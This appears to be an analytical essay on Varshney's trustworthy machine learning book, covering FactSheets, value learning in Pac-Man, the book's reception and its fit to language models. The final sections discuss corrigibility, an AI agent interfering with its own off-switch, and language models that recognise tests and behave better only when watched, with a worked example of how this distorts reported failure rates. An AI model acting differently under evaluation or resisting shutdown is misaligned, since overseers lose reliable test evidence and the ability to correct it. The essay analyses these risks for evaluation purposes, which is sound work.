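The supplier can add test results to the document later but can't remove old ones. The document covers a whole service because one service may contain many models, and a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. A speech translator, for example, might use separate models to recognise speech, translate it and read out the result.

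Varshney and his co-authors compare the FactSheet to a food label because developers who buy a service often lack the expertise of the data scientists who built it. These developers can't evaluate the service themselves, just as shoppers can't analyse soup in a laboratory. A standard format lets both kinds of buyer compare products.

The comparison also shows that some standard measures were missing. A gram of salt is the same in every soup, but in 2018 Arnold and colleagues knew of no standard way to test how sensitive a model is to distribution shift. They wanted outside bodies to fix the metrics, because suppliers might choose flattering ones. Yet they proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first, with suppliers running their own tests, because the format needed discussion and strict rules might hold back a young industry. Early FactSheets would therefore have had the same weakness.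 Arnold and colleagues hoped competition would make FactSheets a practical necessity, as with the Energy Star label on appliances, and thought third-party certification might follow for the highest-stakes uses.

### Conveying what people want

A FactSheet can report a fairness score, but someone has to decide which score to use and how good it must be. Before that, a lender has to decide whether to automate its decisions and which aspects of trustworthiness matter most to the people affected. Varshney wants a diverse panel at the start of a project, and in his 2021 slides he also includes the panel when the team evaluates the model.

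A lender that asks a panel must still decide how to combine the answers. Suppose a borrower, a regulator and a manager rank three candidate models. The borrower wants the fairest, then the clearest, then the most accurate. The regulator wants the clearest, then the most accurate, then the fairest. The manager wants the most accurate, then the fairest, then the clearest. Two of the three prefer the fairest to the clearest, two prefer the clearest to the most accurate, and two prefer the most accurate to the fairest. Whichever model the lender picks, a majority would prefer another.

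People can also convey values by example. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), which Varshney wrote with Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and six others, tried this with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man gets 10 points for each dot he eats, 500 for clearing the maze and 200 for eating a ghost while it is temporarily "scared". He loses 500 if a ghost catches him, and a point for every step. The researchers wanted him to score well without eating ghosts, but never gave him a rule against it.

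They trained one policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, to maximize points, and it averaged 1,676. They trained a second on rewards inferred from 100 demonstration games using inverse reinforcement learning, which finds rewards that would explain observed behaviour. These rewards heavily penalized eating ghosts, and the second policy averaged 1,269 points and 0.03 ghosts per game. No player could score more than 1,370 without eating ghosts.

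A selector then learned which policy to use at each moment. The user sets a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the selector tries to maximize

λ × (inferred reward) + (1 − λ) × (game points)

where both terms include what Pac-Man can expect later in the game. With moderate weights the selector learned a sensible routine. It used the points policy while no ghost was scared, since he couldn't break the rule then, and switched to the other policy as soon as one was. An observer can always see which policy is in charge, though not necessarily why that policy moves left or right. This is why the researchers combined whole policies when they could have merged the two sets of rewards, or the demonstrations, at an earlier stage.

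The experiment shows that a machine can learn an unstated rule from behaviour, but in very favourable conditions. The algorithm could use only four features to explain the demonstrations, and one of them was the number of ghosts eaten, which made the rule much easier to find. The demonstrations came from another program, which the researchers had penalized for eating ghosts and which made a random move 3 percent of the time to imitate human error. The algorithm also overestimated the strength of the rule. In the inferred rewards, eating a ghost is about four times as bad as being caught by one, whereas in the scoring behind the demonstrations it was at most twice as bad. If a demonstrator almost never does something, you can tell that they want to avoid it, but not how much they would give up to avoid it.

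Pac-Man's behavior also depended heavily on the choice of λ. He ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22, which would surprise a user who expected raising λ to make him gradually more ethical.

Varshney's *Publications and Patents* lists a 2019 journal article by the same nine people with a more ambitious title, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. "Ethical" is a generous word for what the agent learns. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) can only presume that Pac-Man's behaviour counts as ethical because he leaves the ghosts alone. The method learns whatever the demonstrators consistently do, so if they were loan officers who consistently turned away one ethnic group, it would learn that rule too. Varshney identifies the same problem in training data from prejudiced judges and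 hiring managers.

### Alignment after the book

Pac-Man has one score and one rule, but people use language models for many kinds of work in many countries, and they don't all want the same things from them. The titles of Varshney's later papers show him turning to this problem. *Alignment Studio* (2024), written with 18 colleagues, is about aligning language models to "particular contextual regulations". The values now come from existing rules instead of demonstrations, which suits companies better because a bank, for example, probably has a code of conduct but is unlikely to have 100 recordings of perfect behaviour.

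His sole-authored *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024) is about whose moral ideas count. Its subtitle includes the phrase "including excluded knowledges" and the Sanskrit term *viśeṣa-dharma*, meaning duties that depend on a person's situation rather than duties everyone shares. AI and Faith's short biography, *Kush Varshney*, describes his work as grounded in moral psychology and non-Western traditions, including the Hindu philosophy of Vedanta. In light of this, his earlier phrase about eliciting "the values of society" looks too simple, because a panel can be diverse in age, sex and income while all its members reason about ethics in much the same way.

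*Scopes of Alignment* (2025), which Varshney and four colleagues presented at a workshop on AI governance, treats the extent of alignment as a separate subject. It had previously been one of several topics under human interaction.

*The Shepherd Test* (2026), which Varshney wrote with Bouneffouf and Riemer, departs further from the book. Its subtitle raises the question of how superintelligent agents will balance care and control in unequal relationships. In the book's examples, people are in charge, and a lender can switch off a model it dislikes. A shepherd looks after the sheep but also decides what happens to them, and in this comparison the people are presumably the sheep. It would then not be enough for people to tell the machine what they want, because the machine would also have to care about them.

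### Whose good purpose is it?

In the book, people do any caring, not the systems they build. The XRDS essay compares social good, part of the fourth attribute (aligned purpose), to kindness and selflessness in a person, but says it lies in what the system is meant to be used for. The 2022 awards on Varshney's CV, for projects with the Greater DC Diaper Bank and Neighborhood Trust Financial Partners, give an idea of the kind of work he means.

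Empowering people takes more than a good cause. In his 2021 slides, Varshney calls for including the people a system affects throughout its development, because this leads to more appropriate solutions. These people have lived experience that the developers lack. For example, a farmer could tell a solar company that her neighbours miss payments before the harvest and catch up afterwards. A data scientist might mistake the missed payments for unwillingness to pay.

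It is less clear that a good purpose is a property of the system. Slides from IBM Research (2020) describe the solar model's task as predicting which customers will pay in full and whose equipment the company will have to repossess. The company could use those predictions to offer struggling families easier terms or to avoid poor families altogether. The model would be the same in both cases, so testing its accuracy or robustness could not reveal how the company was using it.

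Purpose partly shapes a system's design. A company that cared mainly about the families might also predict whether children study longer once there is light in the evening, which would require different data. But the same model can be put to a new purpose if the company changes owner. Aligned purpose therefore makes more sense as a property of a particular use of a system, including the people who run it. A FactSheet helps by recording the intended use. Arnold and colleagues accept that it can't stop a customer from using the service for something else, though it can form the basis of a contract.

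Varshney also argues in his essay that using machine learning to uplift humanity increases trust in the technology. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the technology is trustworthy. For example, a successful project at a diaper bank is not evidence that an unrelated credit model is fair.

In his description of the book, Varshney sets a more demanding standard, that systems should help people "flourish in ways they consent to". Consent is easier to verify from outside than a lender's benevolence, because you can ask applicants whether they knew a model would be used to judge them, whether they knew what data it would use, and whether they had any real chance to refuse.

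## How was the book published, used and received, and how has it aged?

Varshney started writing shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2021 Manning began selling his draft chapters as *Trust in Machine Learning* while he was still writing the book. The publisher expected about 350 pages. It last updated the draft in August 2021, and the book's sales page now has the line "We regret that we will not be publishing this title", without an explanation.

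Varshney linked to the Manning page in his slides for a 2021 talk, and to the book's own website in his slides for a talk in May 2022. The paperback came out between the two talks, on 16 February 2022 according to Goodreads. The new title is better because the old one suggests that the book aims to get people to trust machine learning. One comment on Manning's page reads "Learn to trust machine learning", which is nearly the opposite of what Varshney advises.

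On ACM ByteCast in 2023, Varshney said he had published the book himself because he wanted people all over the world to be able to get and use the knowledge. He saw no point in limiting it to people who could buy an $80 book. The paperback cost $6.85, the lowest price Amazon would let him set. In the first week, a student in Ivory Coast wrote to tell him how useful the book was. He didn't mention Manning, so his answer explains the low price but not why the earlier edition fell through.

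By then he had sold close to a thousand paperbacks, not counting downloads of the free version, which may well have many more readers.

### In the classroom

The best evidence that anyone has used the whole book comes from an undergraduate course at North Carolina State University. Alvarez (2025) designed the course, taught it in spring 2025 and describes it in her doctoral dissertation, *Safety, AI Ethics, and Education*. Varshney's book was the required textbook for the 29 students, and the reading schedule covers all 18 chapters. Alvarez also adapted the course outline from the book. The outline goes from preliminaries and data to basic modelling, reliability, interaction and purpose.

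Alvarez added sociology to the technical material in her course, so students learning about distribution shift also discussed the harms of predictive policing. She did this because Varshney acknowledges that the book lacks sociology. In a passage she quotes, he writes that philosophical, legal, political and other perspectives "may be even more important" than the technical one for understanding machine learning's role in society, but that they are outside the book's scope. This is a large concession, and it is consistent with his theory's difficulty with fairness, where other people must settle the hardest question before the mathematics can start.

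The students' self-rated confidence rose on all 22 learning objectives between the start and end of the course, with p-values below 0.0005. Alvarez takes this as strong evidence that the course was responsible. But she had no comparison group, and the students gave their second set of ratings as part of the final exam. It is also hard to say how much they learned, because most of them left much of the first knowledge test blank. The test had about two hours of questions, and on average they handed it in after 20 minutes. The student comments she quotes are about class discussions, coding labs and pace, rather than the book.

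Alvarez had to simplify the course during the semester, and several students wanted more grounding in Python or machine learning first. The book may therefore work best for readers who already have some technical background, or a teacher.

The book had a smaller role at the University of Michigan-Dearborn. The web page for Eshete's winter course, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Eshete, 2024), lists it first among three main references, but the course has no set textbook. The weekly readings are mostly research papers and don't include the book, though Varshney's XRDS essay is among the readings for the first week.

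Other courses on the subject use no textbook. Stanford University's *CS329T* (2022) relied on slides and readings, and in autumn 2025 courses called Trustworthy Machine Learning at the University of Florida and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute used papers. These courses don't show that instructors rejected Varshney's book, since they didn't choose another textbook either. But one course that requires it and another that recommends it are little basis for calling it a standard text.

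### What readers have said

Manning's page has eight comments from seven people, all favourable, but the publisher chose them and they are about a draft. One praises the book because it "debunks numerous aspects of trustworthiness in Machine Learning", though the reader presumably didn't mean "debunks".

Podcast hosts also praised the book. ZenML's *Trustworthy ML with Kush Varshney* (2022) introduces it as a "concise and clear overview" of how machine learning can go wrong, and the host says he read it enthusiastically. The ByteCast host endorsed it while still partway through. Both hosts work with machine learning, so their praise is some evidence that practitioners find the book readable. But hosts tend to invite authors whose books they like, and they rarely look for mistakes in an interview.

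On Goodreads, the book has no written reviews and three ratings, of four, three and two stars. They average 3 out of 5, but a single five-star rating would raise that to 3.5.

There doesn't seem to be an independent scholarly review. The closest is Alvarez's dissertation, since she had to work with the book for a semester and says what she thinks it needs. (One of her fellowships came from IBM, though nothing suggests that this affected her judgement.) She also cites the book in her survey of the research, as a source for how the field divides into topics. Such a citation shows that the book is a useful overview of the field, but not that researchers have tested its arguments.

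Readers may also confuse the book with O'Reilly's similarly named *Practicing Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Pruksachatkun, McAteer and Majumdar, 2023), which offers development teams a practical blueprint for building secure, robust and less biased systems. Varshney spends more time on whether to build a system at all and what could go wrong if you do.

### Varshney's second thoughts about trust

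Some of the most useful criticism of the wider project comes from papers that Varshney co-wrote. *Humble AI* (2023), written with Knowles, D'Cruz and Richards, is about people whom a system wrongly distrusts. It argues that designers worry too much about trusting untrustworthy people and too little about turning away trustworthy ones, because the second harm is less tangible. It suggests that this is one of the reasons the public distrusts AI, and that it is a good reason.

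A hypothetical loan shows how much this can matter. Suppose a lender makes $100 if a borrower repays and loses $1,000 if she defaults. If p is her chance of repaying, the lender profits on average when 100p is more than 1,000(1 − p), so it should approve her if p is above about 91 percent. Now suppose the lender also counts a $200 harm to each applicant who would have repaid but is refused. The cut-off drops to about 77 percent. Using the same predictions, the lender now also approves applicants whose chance of repaying is between about 77 and 91 percent.

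This is compatible with the book's account of safety, which already requires somebody to put a cost on each outcome. The paper adds a reason to expect lenders to get those costs wrong in a particular direction. A lender sees every default in its accounts but never finds out which of the people it refused would have repaid.

*Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (2023), by Knowles, Fledderjohann, Richards and Varshney, is harder to reconcile with the book. They warn that auditors and regulators who draw up objective indicators of trustworthiness may build in the point of view of privileged people and ignore good reasons that marginalized people have for distrust. Suppose a lender's model passes every test, but women in one district still refuse to use it. They may know things the tests don't measure, such as how the lender treated their mothers or what happens to people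 there who fall behind on payments. But if trustworthiness is just a set of properties that the model has, the women are making a mistake.

You can still distinguish trust from trustworthiness, because people sometimes distrust things that deserve trust. The paper argues that distrust can be evidence about a system, so a lender should find out why people distrust it before trying to change their minds.

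*When Trust is Zero Sum* (2025), which Varshney wrote with Malone, Afroogh and D'Cruz, is about workers who keep their jobs but lose the authority to make decisions. An employer might, for example, forbid them to act unless an AI system agrees. The paper calls this an epistemic harm because it fails to treat qualified people as experts in their own work.

That complicates Varshney's earlier case for teams of people and machines. In the 2018 theorem, the person's role is to make the final answer more accurate, so a loan officer could follow the machine nearly every time if that worked best. The 2025 paper objects to this and proposes a different design, called adversarial collaboration. But if the officer's independence means that more applicants are wrongly denied loans, somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up to preserve her standing as an expert.

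### How well does the scheme fit newer systems?

Varshney's group spent a summer building a system for an organisation that fights discrimination. The system marked which of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals each sentence of a document discussed. Varshney told ByteCast that he sat down with someone from the organisation in January 2023 and ChatGPT did the same job within two minutes.

The book's description of a project, in which a team prepares data, trains a model and evaluates it, is therefore out of date for many users. An organisation that rents a language model usually can't inspect how the developer collected the training data. It can still ask whether the task is worth doing and who might get hurt, and the part of the book about those questions has aged well. Varshney told ByteCast that the whole book is a call not to take shortcuts, advice that matters more when a shortcut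 takes only two minutes.

Varshney also said that if a lender uses a language model to predict defaults, many of the existing fairness tools still work, especially those that adjust a model's predictions after it makes them. But they don't address the new problems of generated text, such as made-up facts, abusive language and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Fairness tools typically compare how often each group gets a certain label, and free text doesn't have labels.

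His own work has moved in this direction. His CV lists *AI Steerability 360* (2026), a toolkit for steering large language models, named like the fairness and explainability toolkits he worked on earlier. Alvarez added discussions of language models to the course because her students were so interested in them. She also suggests extending the book's technical content beyond supervised learning.

The lists from NIST and TrustLLM give another way to look for gaps. They fit Varshney's attributes roughly as follows, though some placements are debatable.

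| Varshney's attribute | NIST | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Basic performance | valid and reliable | truthfulness |
| Reliability | safe; secure and resilient; fair, with harmful bias managed | safety; robustness; fairness |
| Human interaction | accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | transparency; accountability; machine ethics |
| Aligned purpose | | |
| No obvious place | privacy-enhanced | privacy |

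Varshney covers privacy in the material on data, before he gets to the attributes. Truthfulness fits awkwardly under basic performance because a language model's answer may shift to match whatever the user seems to believe, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Average accuracy on neutral questions would miss this. A credit model can be wrong about an applicant, but its prediction doesn't change to match the loan officer's opinion.

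The empty row is more surprising. Neither list has an item for social good or empowerment. Alvarez finds the same gap in research on trustworthy machine learning, where all seven established areas she lists belong under reliability or human interaction. Basic performance needs no special field because the rest of machine learning research already covers it. The same is not true of aligned purpose, which is the most distinctive part of Varshney's scheme but has the fewest methods for checking whether a system has it.

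*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, the 2026 survey, adds human control and corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Value alignment is the closest concept in Varshney's scheme, but people change their minds, and a system that has correctly learned their earlier instructions might still resist new ones. Varshney's example of a switch that stops a train works because the train can't interfere with the switch. If an AI agent can edit files and run programs, engineers also have to test whether the switch will still work when they need it.

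### When a model can recognise a test

FactSheets and similar documents depend on test results, which are only useful if a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Alvarez opens her dissertation with the example of Volkswagen, which installed software in its cars that recognised the conditions of an official test and cut emissions during the test. American regulators therefore saw lower emissions than the cars really produced.

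An ordinary credit model can't detect that it is being tested unless somebody builds in that ability, but a language model may be able to do so without being designed to.

Varshney's argument about mismatched distributions wasn't about this problem, but it extends to it quite naturally. Let H be harmful behaviour and S be the model suspecting a test. Then the rate of harm in real use is

P(H) = P(H | S) · P(S) + P(H | not S) · P(not S)

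where P(S) is how often the model suspects a test in real use. Suppose testers do 1,000 runs, and the model suspects a test in 960 of them and never misbehaves in those. In the other 40 it misbehaves twice. The FactSheet would report a rate of 0.2 percent. If the model suspects a test in only 10 percent of real cases, and otherwise behaves as it did in the runs, the rate in use will be 4.5 percent, which is more than 20 times as high.

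Even if the model had behaved perfectly in all 40 of those runs, a true failure rate of up to about 7 percent would still be consistent with the result. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly, because just one in 25 is informative.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave better. Testers can compare runs with and without suspicion, and a FactSheet for a language model should report the two separately. But they can only sort the runs this way if the model's written reasoning shows whether it suspects a test. If they make the tests more realistic, a later model may pick up on other clues. The mismatch then changes in response to attempts to fix it, as with evasion attacks.
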